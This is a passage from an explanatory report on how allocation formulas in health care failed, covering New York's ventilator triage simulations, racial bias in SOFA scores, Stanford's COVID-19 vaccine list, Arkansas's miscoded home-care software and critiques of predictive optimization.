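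Almost all the evidence about these protocols therefore comes from simulations. Researchers usually apply a protocol to the records of patients who received a ventilator, and assume that anyone denied one would have died. Because they know which patients survived, they can count the survivors who would have been denied a ventilator. They can't observe how doctors would have behaved, for example whether a committee would actually have taken a ventilator from a patient who was slowly improving.

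### Taking ventilators away too soon

A 2022 simulation applied New York's ventilator triage rules to 884 COVID-19 patients at one hospital system. To test the cut-offs alone, it ignored how many ventilators were available and withheld or withdrew one from every patient rated blue, the lowest priority. Within 11 days, 742 patients would have been denied a ventilator or lost one, including 280 who survived in reality. The rules performed worse the longer a patient had been on a ventilator.

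| Check | Patients turned away or removed | Share who actually survived |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 121 | 25.6% |
| Day 2 | 404 | 33.7% |
| Day 5 | 162 | 46.3% |
| Day 7 | 49 | 69.4% |

Half of ventilated COVID-19 patients spent more than ten days on a ventilator, compared with about two days for the pre-pandemic patients whom Wunsch and colleagues studied. A rule that required improvement within 48 hours therefore treated slow recovery as failure. In a simulation, Walsh and colleagues postponed the first check from day 2 to day 5, and the number of survivors rose by 49 per cent.

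Assuming that every blue patient is removed from a ventilator exaggerates the harm, since a real committee would remove one only when someone else was waiting. The 2023 simulation corrected this by recreating the surge day by day with 250 ventilators, 95 per cent of the hospital system's pre-pandemic stock. Demand exceeded 250 for about 15 days, during which 674 patients needed a ventilator. The researchers ran the protocol 10,000 times because its lotteries could produce different results each time.

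In an average run, the committee moved 154 ventilators from one patient to another. About 71 of the patients who lost a ventilator had actually survived, compared with about 53 of those who received one. On these figures, moving the ventilators would have caused about 18 more deaths. Of all the patients who were denied a ventilator or removed from one under the protocol, 44.4 per cent would have survived, against 34.8 per cent of the recipients. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06), and the data come from a single hospital system, so the exact loss is uncertain. Still, under a protocol meant to save the most lives, the recipients should have had a clearly higher survival rate.

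Walsh and colleagues then divided the blue group by current SOFA score, so that the sickest would lose their ventilators first. This version affected more patients, 188 instead of 164, but only 25.3 per cent of them would have survived. The number of potential survivors who would have lost their ventilators therefore fell from about 73 to about 47. The researchers designed and tested the change on the same patients, so these results probably overstate its benefit.

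The task force kept the 120-hour check despite having some warning of the problem. A footnote in its 2015 guidelines cites a critic who had looked at an earlier test of the Ontario method and pointed out that many of the patients who lost their ventilators at that check would have survived if they had kept them.

### Unequal errors by race

*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a given SOFA score corresponded to the same risk of death for Black and White patients. It used records of 95,549 people admitted to intensive care at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. In the highest-priority band of New York's triage protocol, 4.0 per cent of Black patients died, compared with 5.1 per cent of White patients. In the lowest-priority band, Black patients also had lower odds of death than White patients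 after the researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals. The score therefore overestimated Black patients' risk of death.

The kidney component was the main source of the error. Black patients had 9 per cent lower odds of death than White patients with the same kidney points. The component relies on creatinine, which also distorted the US kidney and liver lists. Hermsen and colleagues note that SOFA also gives someone with long-standing kidney disease much the same points as someone whose kidneys have just failed. Long-standing kidney disease is more common among Black patients.

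*Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19* (Bhavani, Luo and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 998 ventilated patients in the Chicago area to estimate the effects of such errors in a shortage. The simulation drew patients two at a time, gave one ventilator to the higher-ranked patient in each pair, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times for each protocol.

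| Protocol | Share of all patients who survived |
|---|---|
| Lottery | 31.1% |
| SOFA bands, then a lottery | 32.9% |
| SOFA and severe illness, then age | 33.5% |
| Youngest first | 34.7% |

Under both protocols that used SOFA, 29 per cent of Black patients survived. Under the lottery, Black, White and Hispanic patients survived at similar rates, so the racial gap in survival under the SOFA protocols came from how they ranked patients. Black patients in Chicago had an average SOFA score of 9.2, compared with 7.5 for White patients, and more of them had a severe long-term illness.

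The paper reports that 18 per cent of pairs tied under the SOFA-only protocol. That figure is probably too low, because at least a third of randomly chosen pairs must tie when there are three bands.

Herington and colleagues found the reverse in Rochester, where White patients had slightly higher SOFA scores than Black patients and were slightly less likely to get a ventilator under most protocols. The researchers suspect their hospitals served an unusual mix of patients. The same protocol could therefore disadvantage different groups in different cities.

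### The disability complaints

Disability advocates objected to protocols that ranked people lower because of a diagnosis or a long-term illness. In 2020 the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance that hospitals should not deny care because of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life or judgements about a person's worth based on disability or age. Pennsylvania revised its triage plan that April and Tennessee in June, and the office then closed complaints against both. In 2021 it also advised Arizona on age and disability discrimination. Walsh and colleagues report that further guidance in 2022 led several more states to change their protocols.

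A long-term illness may make a patient less likely to survive the present emergency, or it may shorten the patient's life afterwards. If the 40-year-old man's cancer does not affect his chance of leaving hospital alive, Maryland's 4 extra points reflect only the years he is likely to lose later. Someone who wants to save the most years of life could accept that. But a list of diagnoses is a crude way to estimate those years, since people with the same diagnosis can have very different prospects. The legal objection is strongest when a protocol assigns points from such a list without predicting the individual patient's survival.

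In 2021, the Maryland researchers replaced their protocol's list of illnesses with a single criterion, an illness likely to cause death within a year, and reduced the penalty from 4 points to 3. A group at the University of Pittsburgh removed moderate illnesses from its protocol and later replaced both SOFA and the list of illnesses with mortality estimates.

New York's guidelines avoided using most long-term diagnoses, but they created another difficulty for disabled people. Someone who permanently uses a ventilator at home is exempt from triage, but if they go to hospital, the guidelines treat them like any other patient who needs a ventilator. The task force saw this as a compromise between protecting a vulnerable group and treating all hospital patients equally. The rule would also give people who depend on ventilators a strong reason to avoid hospital, even when they needed treatment.

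### Age, years of life and lotteries

New York's task force refused to rank adults by age because it considered doing so discriminatory. It also argued that age already affects a patient's general health and that an older person may have a better outlook than a younger one. Age counts only when a child and an adult are tied, in which case the child gets priority.

This choice sacrificed a good predictor of death. Among 2,648 adults who went into hospital with COVID-19 in the north-eastern US, age alone had a C-statistic of 0.795, significantly better than SOFA, according to *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*. Age is a weaker guide among people who are already critically ill, but it still helps. Hermsen and colleagues combined the two measures:

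score = SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

Each decade of life adds as much risk as 2.6 SOFA points. A 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 10 has a combined score of 13.1, and a 75-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 has 18.8. New York would give the older patient higher priority (red) than the younger one (yellow), although under this formula the younger patient has the better chance of survival.

Adding age to SOFA raised the C-statistic in the test hospitals from 0.54 to 0.62, which is still poor. Age improved calibration more. SOFA alone overestimated mortality in patients under 40 (13 per cent predicted, 5 per cent observed) and underestimated it in patients over 80 (14 per cent predicted, 31 per cent observed).

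The researchers, including Govind Persad, who co-wrote the 2009 proposal to favour young adults, argue that US law allows this use of age. The Age Discrimination Act lets a programme use age to estimate something it needs to know but cannot practically measure directly, such as a patient's chance of survival. They point out that health agencies already used age to set priorities for COVID-19 vaccines. No court has ruled on how the civil rights office's guidance applies to triage.

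A protocol can use age to predict survival, or it can give younger people priority because they have more years to gain or have lived fewer years. These approaches are different, but in practice they may favour many of the same patients. Herington and colleagues simulated a shortage with one ventilator for every two patients and compared each protocol with a lottery. They estimated life-years from life tables, adjusting for other illnesses. The figures are per 1,000 patients in each group.

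| Protocol | Lives saved | Life-years saved | Black lives saved | White lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 3,419 | 101.6 | 4.4 |
| Colorado 2020 (SOFA, other illnesses and age) | 26.3 | 2,681 | 86.0 | 7.7 |
| SOFA without bands | 16.6 | 842 | 41.1 | 12.4 |
| New York | 13.1 | 409 | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| Maryland | 8.5 | 423 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

The protocols that saved the most lives also saved the most life-years, so planners in this case would not have had to choose between those aims. But both aims conflicted with equality between racial groups, because Black patients were younger on average and gained far more than White patients from rules that favoured youth.

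Herington and colleagues describe New York's more equal result as "levelling down", a philosophers' term for achieving equality by making some people worse off without helping anyone. Their figures do not quite fit this description, because New York's protocol saved about nine more White patients per 1,000 than the youngest-first rule did. The term better fits the comparison with unbanded SOFA, because replacing New York's bands with the full score would have saved 25 more Black patients per 1,000 and about one fewer White patient per 1,000.

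The simulation allocated each ventilator once and left out New York's later checks. The differences between the rules also shrank when the shortage was milder. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, the youngest-first rule saved only about three more lives per 1,000 than New York's.

The totals don't show how a youngest-first rule would affect survival at different ages. In the Chicago simulation, 76 per cent of patients under 40 and 2.6 per cent of those aged 80 or over survived under that rule, compared with 40 and 24 per cent under the lottery. Many people would find it hard to accept a policy that gave the oldest patients almost no chance of survival, even if it saved more lives overall.

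A lottery would give everyone the same chance of a ventilator and would not rely on a measurement that could be biased, but the simulations suggest that more patients would die. In Chicago, a lottery would have led to 18 more deaths per 1,000 patients than the SOFA-only protocol, and in Rochester it would have led to 13 more than New York's bands. Neither comparison includes the repeated checks, which may have cancelled out some or all of the protocols' advantage.

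### The case for a written rule

Without a protocol, doctors would still have had to choose who got a ventilator. The task force considered leaving this to their judgement but rejected the idea as too subjective. A doctor might also have had to take a ventilator from one of their own patients to save another. A written rule and a separate committee let the doctor keep working for the patient and let other people review the decisions afterwards. "First come, first served" is simpler, but like waiting time on an organ list, it favours people who can get to care early.

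A written rule can also be tested before anyone uses it. Researchers found the problem with New York's timed checks by running the rule on old records, which they could not have done with a doctor's unwritten judgement. The task force had acknowledged that its protocol was untested. It therefore recommended voluntary guidelines instead of binding regulations, and wanted hospitals to collect data during a pandemic so that officials could revise the rules.

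These are good reasons to write a rule down, but they do not show that New York's rule would have done better than doctors deciding for themselves. None of the simulations included that alternative. An experienced doctor might have recognized that a COVID-19 patient with a stable score on day 7 had a good chance of surviving, but the protocol could not take this into account.

### Revisions since the pandemic

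Colorado changed its version of SOFA in 2021 to reduce the racial bias that planners attributed to creatinine. Intensive-care specialists have since revised the score for the first time in about 30 years. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* drew on data from 1,319 intensive-care units in nine countries, and the new version has different thresholds and accounts for modern treatments. Like the original, it is meant to describe organ failure. A state that put SOFA-2 into an old triage protocol would still need to check whether the score could rank patients who mostly had the same failing organ.

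In May 2026 Walsh and colleagues published the method for a simulation comparing eight complete triage strategies, including New York's original and improved rules, the Maryland and Pittsburgh protocols, a lottery, and first come, first served. The simulation uses the records of 2,365 ventilated patients from New York's first wave and includes the repeated checks that most earlier comparisons left out. The researchers have completed the runs and plan to publish the survival results separately.

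## Hand-written rules: Stanford's vaccine list and Arkansas's home-care hours

Hospitals rarely used their ventilator protocols, but they had to ration vaccine as soon as the first COVID-19 doses arrived in December 2020. Stanford Medicine, in California, ranked its staff with a points formula. Its list for the first 5,000 doses included only seven of its more than 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who were treating many of its COVID-19 patients.

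In 2016, Arkansas began using a formula to decide how many hours of help disabled people would receive at home, and almost half of them lost hours. Like Stanford's vaccine formula, it consisted of written rules that a computer applied. Stanford's formula appears to have worked as written, but the Arkansas software also contained mistakes that the state discovered only after people sued.

### How Stanford scored its staff

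Each employee got a score between 0 and 3.48, and those with higher scores had priority for the vaccine, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). Most of what outsiders know about the formula comes from a slide that MIT Technology Review obtained. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) describes the slide.

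| Category | What earned points |
|---|---|
| Employee | Age, including points for being over 65 or under 25 |
| Job | How common COVID-19 was in the person's role and department |
| Job | Percentage positive for COVID-19 in that role and department |
| Job | The role's share of all the COVID-19 tests Stanford had collected |
| Guidelines | Guidance from the California Department of Public Health |

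BigDATAwire notes that two of the job factors look oddly similar, and questions whether the share of tests reflects risk. One problem is that this share depends on how many people do the job. If Stanford had collected 20,000 tests, a job with 4,000 people who each took two would account for 40 per cent of them. A job with 100 people who each took four would account for only 2 per cent, although they were tested twice as often.

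Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports that a chief resident told colleagues they had lost out because they were young and had no assigned "location" to enter in the calculation. Residents rotate between units, so the formula lacked information about the exposure that should have raised their priority. The points for people under 25 would have helped few of them, since most American doctors are older than that when they finish medical school.

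Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that most residents and fellows were due to receive one of the first 10,000 doses. Leaders had not realized that age would keep almost all of them out of the first 5,000. A manager who checked only the allocation of all 10,000 doses could have thought it reasonable.

### Deaths or infections

Stanford had to decide whether to aim at preventing deaths or infections, as Ross and Brodwin (2020) explain in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*. The choice can change which of two doctors is vaccinated first. These invented figures are for 10,000 people like each doctor over a few months without a vaccine.

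| | Aged 68, seeing patients by video | Aged 29, in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 200 | 2,000 |
| Deaths per 10,000 infections | 200 | 2 |
| **Deaths** | **4** | **0.4** |

The older doctor comes first if the aim is to prevent deaths among staff, and the resident comes first if it is to prevent infections. Niraj Sehgal, Stanford's chief medical officer, told *The Stanford Daily* that a hospital giving more weight to severe illness will rank younger workers lower. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the care-management score, examined the formula for the *San Francisco Chronicle* and thought it gave too much weight to age and too little to exposure.

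Hospital staff were vaccinated before the public largely because they were exposed to the virus and hospitals needed them at work. Preventing deaths was a respectable aim, but not the main one. Whitney Robinson, an epidemiologist quoted in Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, observed that Stanford had applied an age ranking to a group chosen for its theoretical exposure. A 68-year-old who worked from home for Stanford was in no more danger than many other 68-year-olds, who had to wait.

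### The protest and the new list

The chief residents wrote to Stanford's leaders on Thursday 17 December. According to Wamsley, in *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents*, they understood that leaders had identified the error on Tuesday and decided not to revise the plan before releasing it. Sehgal declined to say whether leaders had known of an error in the formula, but said that the lists were meant for review, that people took them as final, and that Stanford began correcting the problem on Thursday morning. By either account, Stanford had at least a day's warning before vaccinations began.

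On Friday, more than 200 residents and fellows, by The Stanford Daily's count, turned an event celebrating the first vaccinations into a protest. "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work," a manager told the crowd. Obermeyer objected to this kind of explanation because Stanford's own staff had designed the formula. Blaming the algorithm drew attention away from their choice of weights and from the decision to release the list.

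The word "algorithm" also made the method sound more sophisticated than it was. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the technique as machine learning, even though it describes the formula as rules-based.

Karen Hao, who reported on the formula for MIT Technology Review, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that no residents had helped to design the process and that staff had no way to report problems with it. Andrew Beam of Harvard suggested to Ross and Brodwin that, before using the tool, Stanford could have asked staff to enter their job, age and level of training in it. Counting the residents among the top 5,000 names would have been an even simpler test.

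Stanford abandoned the list that evening and vaccinated people in the order they arrived until the day's doses ran out. One resident queued for 90 minutes. The head of surgery had already asked colleagues with early appointments to bring a resident to take their place. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received a dose.

Departments then named their own highest-risk workers. The revised plan sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure, with intensive care, emergency and COVID-19 units at the top, and still took account of age and health. According to Leonard, division chiefs and other leaders decided that faculty on the original list would wait until all front-line residents and fellows had been vaccinated.

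The University of California, San Francisco, had used a simpler rule from the start. It put everyone who worked in its high-risk areas, including cleaners, in the same group. One surgical fellow told the *Chronicle* about being picked from that group by lottery. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated there were nurses and residents.

### A national plan with sound principles

National vaccine planners also had trouble turning their aims into priority groups. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, adopted three principles: maximize benefits and minimize harms, promote justice, and reduce health inequities. Some bioethicists accept these principles but argue that the committee's recommendations contradicted them.

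The committee put all health care personnel in the first phase, together with residents of long-term care homes. It defined personnel so broadly that the group contained about 21 million people, and hospitals included laboratory researchers and others who never saw patients. Giving these workers early doses delayed protection for people at much higher risk.

The next phase covered front-line workers in other essential jobs and everyone aged 75 or over. A healthy 75-year-old therefore ranked ahead of a 73-year-old with diabetes and advanced heart failure. The age limit also favoured White Americans, because about 10 per cent of them were at least 75, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of people in racial and ethnic minorities. The plan did not direct extra doses to places with more COVID-19.

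The phases ranged in size from 24 million to 129 million people, and the committee did not specify how to choose among people within a phase. Many health departments served whoever booked first, which favoured people with free time and a good internet connection. The critics preferred choosing people by lottery and contacting them directly.

Age is easy to check, and people aged 75 or over accounted for about half of COVID-19 deaths before vaccines were available. The committee had never ranked or weighted its principles, so it could defend most choices by appealing to one of them. That makes it hard to prove that the age limit mistranslated those principles. The criticism of first come, first served is stronger, because a race for appointments served none of the three principles well.

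### How Arkansas converted answers into hours

Arkansas's ARChoices programme pays for attendants who help older and disabled people with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating. It is meant to keep them out of nursing homes and is part of Medicaid, the public insurance system for people on low incomes. Until the end of 2015, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help they needed, up to 56 a week for disabled adults under 65.

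State officials said this left room for favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but recipients replied that there was no evidence of either. The Arkansas Department of Human Services also says that federal regulators approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

From January 2016, nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but software set the hours. Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, reports that only about 60 of the questions counted. The software scored the answers to those and used a kind of flowchart to sort people into groups. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented people whose hours fell, says in its guide *ARChoices* that there were 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

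On many questions, a score of 3 meant that someone needed limited assistance and 4 meant extensive assistance. For some people, a one-point difference on any of a few questions changed their care by dozens of hours a month.

InterRAI, an international non-profit coalition of health researchers, had designed the system of groups. The system estimated how much care one group needed relative to another, but the state chose the actual hours. If one group needs twice as much care as another, a state can give them 40 and 20 hours a week or 30 and 15 without changing how accurately the system sorts people. Legal Aid of Arkansas says the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind its choice of hours.

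A department review in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of recipients, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said many others had gained hours but gave no figures for the size of the changes. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. People in a later lawsuit described going without food, staying in soiled clothing and facing a greater risk of falls, according to a case summary by Midpage (2017).

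### The mistakes that came out in court

Legal Aid sued in federal court in 2016 on behalf of recipients, including an elderly woman, Ethel Jacobs. At the trial that October, Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had led the system's design, to work out Jacobs's group from her assessment. Fries got a different group from the one the software had assigned. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software was using the wrong calculation, and the state agreed to restore her hours.

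The company that ran the software, the Center for Information Management, had used a version of the formula that ignored diabetes-related problems. Fries later estimated that this had reduced care for about 19 per cent of recipients. A separate coding mistake mishandled cerebral palsy and gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

The company's president accepted that the cerebral palsy problem was an error but said that, as far as the company knew, the version without diabetes was the right one. New York also used that version. Fries, too, declined to call the omission of diabetes an error, although his report to the state found the version with diabetes a "slightly better" match for Arkansas.

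These faults, like Stanford's, gave people the wrong priority or too little care, but different checks would have found them.

| Fault | Did the software follow the intended rule? | How to find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford gave age too much weight | Yes | Count the residents in the first 5,000 |
| Arkansas's software mishandled cerebral palsy | No | Work out some people's groups by hand |
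| Arkansas's software ignored diabetes | Disputed | Run both versions on the same people |
| Arkansas gave some groups too few hours | Yes | See whether people can manage on those hours |

Reading the rules would not have revealed Arkansas's cerebral palsy mistake or the untested change to the UK's liver software. Stanford could have checked its code line by line and found nothing wrong. In Arkansas, looking at the results was not enough either, because officials expected the new rules to reduce some people's care, so a cut caused by a coding mistake looked the same as an intended one.

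### Why appeals did not find them

According to De Liban, nurses told recipients, "It's not me; it's the computer." The nurses could not change the hours, but blaming the computer hid both the coding mistakes and the state's decision about how much care to pay for. Legal Aid of Arkansas says the official in charge of the programme and senior staff testified that they did not understand the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

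Recipients could appeal and argue that a nurse had recorded an answer wrongly, but they would have needed to know the formula to show that the software had mishandled a correct answer. At one point before the court ruled, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. Even so, when officials learned of the cerebral palsy mistake, some suggested in emails seen by Lecher that people who had not appealed had given up their right to a remedy. Another official argued for compensating them.

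Idaho went further and refused to disclose its own home-care formula, calling it a trade secret, after some people's funding fell by as much as 42 per cent. A lawsuit revealed that the state had thrown away most of the data it collected to build the formula because they were so flawed. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports that officials hearing appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the results.

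Formulas can divide limited care more consistently than individual nurses can, and Fries cited studies supporting this one. Fries saw no problem with a formula that most people could not understand, and compared it to a washing machine. But an owner can see when a washing machine has failed to clean the clothes, while Dobbs could see that 32 hours were too few without being able to tell whether the number was a mistake. Fries had advised Arkansas to phase in the changes and let people adjust the results, and said the state had ignored the advice.

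### What the courts required

The courts mostly ruled on whether Arkansas had given people enough information. In November 2016, in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found for Jacobs on the claim that the state had given inadequate notice, but rejected the claim that the programme lacked standards people could ascertain. The state began listing which answers had changed since a person's last assessment, then resumed using the formula.

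Seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017, alleging that their hours had fallen by an average of 43 per cent (summarized in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*). In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the formula for anyone, because the public notice of the new rules had not properly described it. The department brought the formula back within days under an emergency rule, which the judge then suspended.

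De Liban wanted the state to go back to letting nurses decide the hours, but a federal Medicaid official told the state it could not use nurses' discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. With no approved alternative, almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 overdue reassessments piled up. The judge lifted the ban in October 2018, after the department had held public hearings and adopted a permanent rule. None of these rulings required the state to show that the hours met people's needs.

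Arkansas switched to another method in January 2019. De Liban told The Markup that a new eligibility assessment removed about 30 per cent of existing recipients from the programme.

In 2023 Arkansas agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit by three people whose care it had cut while their appeals were pending. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023) reports that recipients who appeal in time will now keep their existing care automatically unless they opt out. This gives people time to look for a mistake before they lose their care, though it does not make the mistake easier to find.

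### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A similar dispute about who makes the decision involves nH Predict, a tool that predicts how much care patients will need and when they can be discharged. A lawsuit filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used it to deny care to older people in its Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older Americans. The case could involve thousands of people in 21 states, Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*.

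Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that by late September 2026 the lawsuit had survived a major challenge and the company had been forced to hand over internal information. Casey Ross, one of the reporters who investigated the tool, told Marketplace that Medicare had said insurers could not leave these decisions to their own algorithms and had to involve a person. How much this protects patients depends on whether that person can overrule the prediction. In Arkansas, a nurse was present at every assessment but could not change the home-care hours.

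## The cases compared: what failed, who noticed and how long it took

This table compares ten faults from the cases above. The time to discovery runs from the formula's first use or publication to the first clear public evidence of the fault. Several figures are approximate.

| Case | Stated aim | What it measured or rewarded | Kind of fault | Who found it | Time to discovery | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
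| Care-management score | Find the patients in greatest need | Predicted cost | Wrong target | Researchers with hospital data | At least 6 years | New label tested; unclear if hospitals received it |
| UK liver score | Gain the most years of life | Years gained within five | Short horizon | Patient group, then a patient and the press | Warning 3 years before launch; nearly 6 years after it | Need-based score recommended in 2025 |
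| US kidney list | Start waiting time at a set level of kidney function | An estimate raised for Black patients | Biased input | Kidney specialists | About 11 years | Race-free estimate; lost time restored |
| US liver list (MELD) | Put those nearest death first | Creatinine, with no allowance for sex | Biased input | Researchers comparing women and men | Unclear; 21 years to the correction | Extra points for women |
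| US lung score | Fair access for every blood type | At most half a point for type O | Effect of weights | Routine monitoring | 4 months | New blood type points |
| US heart tiers | Put the most urgent first | The treatment a patient was receiving | Strategic response | Researchers and OPTN | About 2 years | Stricter evidence for balloon pumps |
| Grades for organ agencies | More organs transplanted | Transplants, whoever received them | Strategic response (cause disputed) | Researchers and journalists | About 4 years | Federal oversight and a dashboard |
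| New York ventilator protocol | Save the most lives | Organ failure scores and quick improvement | Short horizon | Researchers using old records | 7 years | Later checks, so far only in simulation |
| Stanford vaccine list | Protect staff at risk | Mostly age | Effect of weights | The residents it left out | Days | List abandoned |
| Arkansas home care | Match hours to need | A miscoded version of the rules | Coding error | A lawsuit | 9 months | Hours restored for one claimant; method later replaced |

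The table can include only faults that somebody found, so typical delays may be longer than those listed. It also cannot show which method of finding faults works best, because nobody knows how many faults each method missed.

### Kinds of fault

Some formulas belong in more than one row. The UK liver score, for example, counted survival only up to five years, a short horizon that also meant urgency determined the ranking. Its cancer anomaly was a separate fault that probably came from biased data.

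Creatinine caused problems in the kidney list, the liver list and the ventilator protocols. Each body found and corrected the problem separately. Colorado changed its ventilator score in 2021, and OPTN changed its kidney rules in 2022 and its liver formula in 2023. A shared record of known problems with common inputs might have made some of these corrections faster.

Coding errors are the easiest failures to settle, because there is a written rule to compare the software with. Correcting any other kind means reconsidering a choice about values. To remove the liver score's bias against younger adults, for example, NHSBT has to decide whether 30 extra years of life should count for more than 14.

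Strategic responses are the hardest to find in advance because they don't appear in records from before the rule. A designer who tests a formula on old data can miss them completely.

### Why accuracy checks missed the faults

The standard test of a predictive model measures its predictions against the target variable, which is assumed to be the truth. The care-management score would have passed that test, and so would a perfect model of survival within five years.

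Accuracy figures also average over all patients, so they can hide a large effect on one group. MELD 3.0 improved overall accuracy so little that a developer could easily have dismissed the improvement, yet it moved many women up the list. The Stanford list's accuracy could not be checked, because its points did not predict any single outcome. The heart committee checked the death rate among patients on balloon pumps, but only under the old tiers.

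Developers' own figures can be wrong even when the target is reasonable. In 2017 Epic, a large US medical software company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic claimed an AUC (equivalent to the C-statistic) of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals used the tool, but a 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. An independent accuracy test was enough to expose this problem, but for most of the faults in the table, somebody had to compare the formula's results with a quantity it was not built to predict, such as illness, or count who was receiving the resource.

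### Who found the faults

Outside researchers gave the fullest explanations, but hospitals and companies rarely give them the data, let alone the freedom to publish whatever they find. Obermeyer and colleagues note that most people who study commercial algorithms have to work from the outside, which can reveal a disparity without showing its cause. Their own team had the data, had no contact with the manufacturer until it had finished, and had no confidentiality agreement limiting what it could publish.

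Narayanan and colleagues argue that Sarah Meredith's use of a public calculator shows that allocation formulas are not inscrutable, because a patient needs to know only how the formula treats a single case. But the calculator could not show how many younger patients were losing out, which took two decades of Scottish records to establish. Nor would a calculator have revealed the harm to lung patients with type O blood, which depended on who else was waiting and which donors became available.

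Reporting a fault in a journal does not guarantee that anyone will notice it. The liver score mostly measured need, but the earliest report of this that Narayanan and colleagues could find came about a decade after the score was developed. It appeared in a journal's comment-and-response pages, which few people outside the field would read.

Routine monitoring found the lung problem within four months because the committee had already decided to count transplants by blood type. NHSBT also monitored its liver scheme, but its main measures could not detect the loss of later years of life.

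Simulation has a mixed record. It could have prevented harm altogether, but the lung simulation contained an error that hid the fault, and the UK's developers apparently missed warning signs in theirs. Researchers exposed the weakness of New York's timed checks by running them on records from the pandemic. Records from earlier years might have shown the weakness less clearly, since those patients usually came off the ventilator sooner.

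In Arkansas, the lawsuit gave recipients an expert who worked out a claimant's hours under oath, which they could not get from an appeal. But they needed a legal aid organization to bring the case. Journalists were seldom the first to find a fault and mattered more in getting institutions to respond. Wang and colleagues observe that many decision-making systems shut down only after researchers or reporters publicly showed how they really performed.

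The speed of discovery also depended on what the people affected could see. Stanford's residents could compare notes within hours, and Arkansas recipients knew at once they had lost help, even if they didn't know why. A Black patient whose estimated kidney function was too high saw only a plausible number on a laboratory report. Many patients ranked by a care-management score would not have known the score existed.

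### Warnings that came early

Some people had reason to expect several of these faults. The patient group objected to the five-year cap three years before the UK liver scheme began. Commenters in 2016 predicted that the heart tiers would encourage the use of balloon pumps, and a footnote in New York's guidelines cited a critic of the 120-hour check. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that researchers had known for at least two decades that the US spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs.

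Designers can't act on every objection. Some predictions made during consultations turn out to be wrong, and nobody has counted how many. The heart committee did at least test its warning against the data available at the time.

The lung committee's approach was better because it monitored the risk it had decided not to act on. NHSBT could have done the same with the patient group's warning by reporting how ill patients of different ages had to be before they were offered a liver.

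### The case against predictive formulas

Wang and colleagues go further than asking for better checks. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that apply machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. From a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages they drew 47 possible examples, and they studied eight in detail, including Impact Pro, the care-management score. They make seven objections to such systems:

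- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, because the people at highest risk may not be the ones a programme can help.
- The target variable differs from the construct.
- The people in the training data differ from those the system is used on.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict with any method.
- Errors fall unequally on different groups, and no statistical adjustment can satisfy every definition of fairness at once.
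- A proper appeals process uses up much of the time and money that automation saves.
- People change their behaviour to improve their scores.

The study found at least partial evidence for each objection in all eight systems. For Impact Pro, most of the evidence was partial or circumstantial, which can mean it came from a similar system or from the researchers' own reasoning. The researchers attribute such gaps to companies' secrecy. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, and offer 27 questions for the developer to answer. The abstract of the journal version, *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), instead says that the problems cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

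In a comment on the article by Narayanan and colleagues, who also wrote the earlier paper, a reader made the obvious reply that any system with too few organs needs some rule. The reader pointed out that the UK's previous liver rule "was also a statistical rule", only with fewer variables, and added that a complaint against all rules would be an argument for anarchism and would have little to do with AI.

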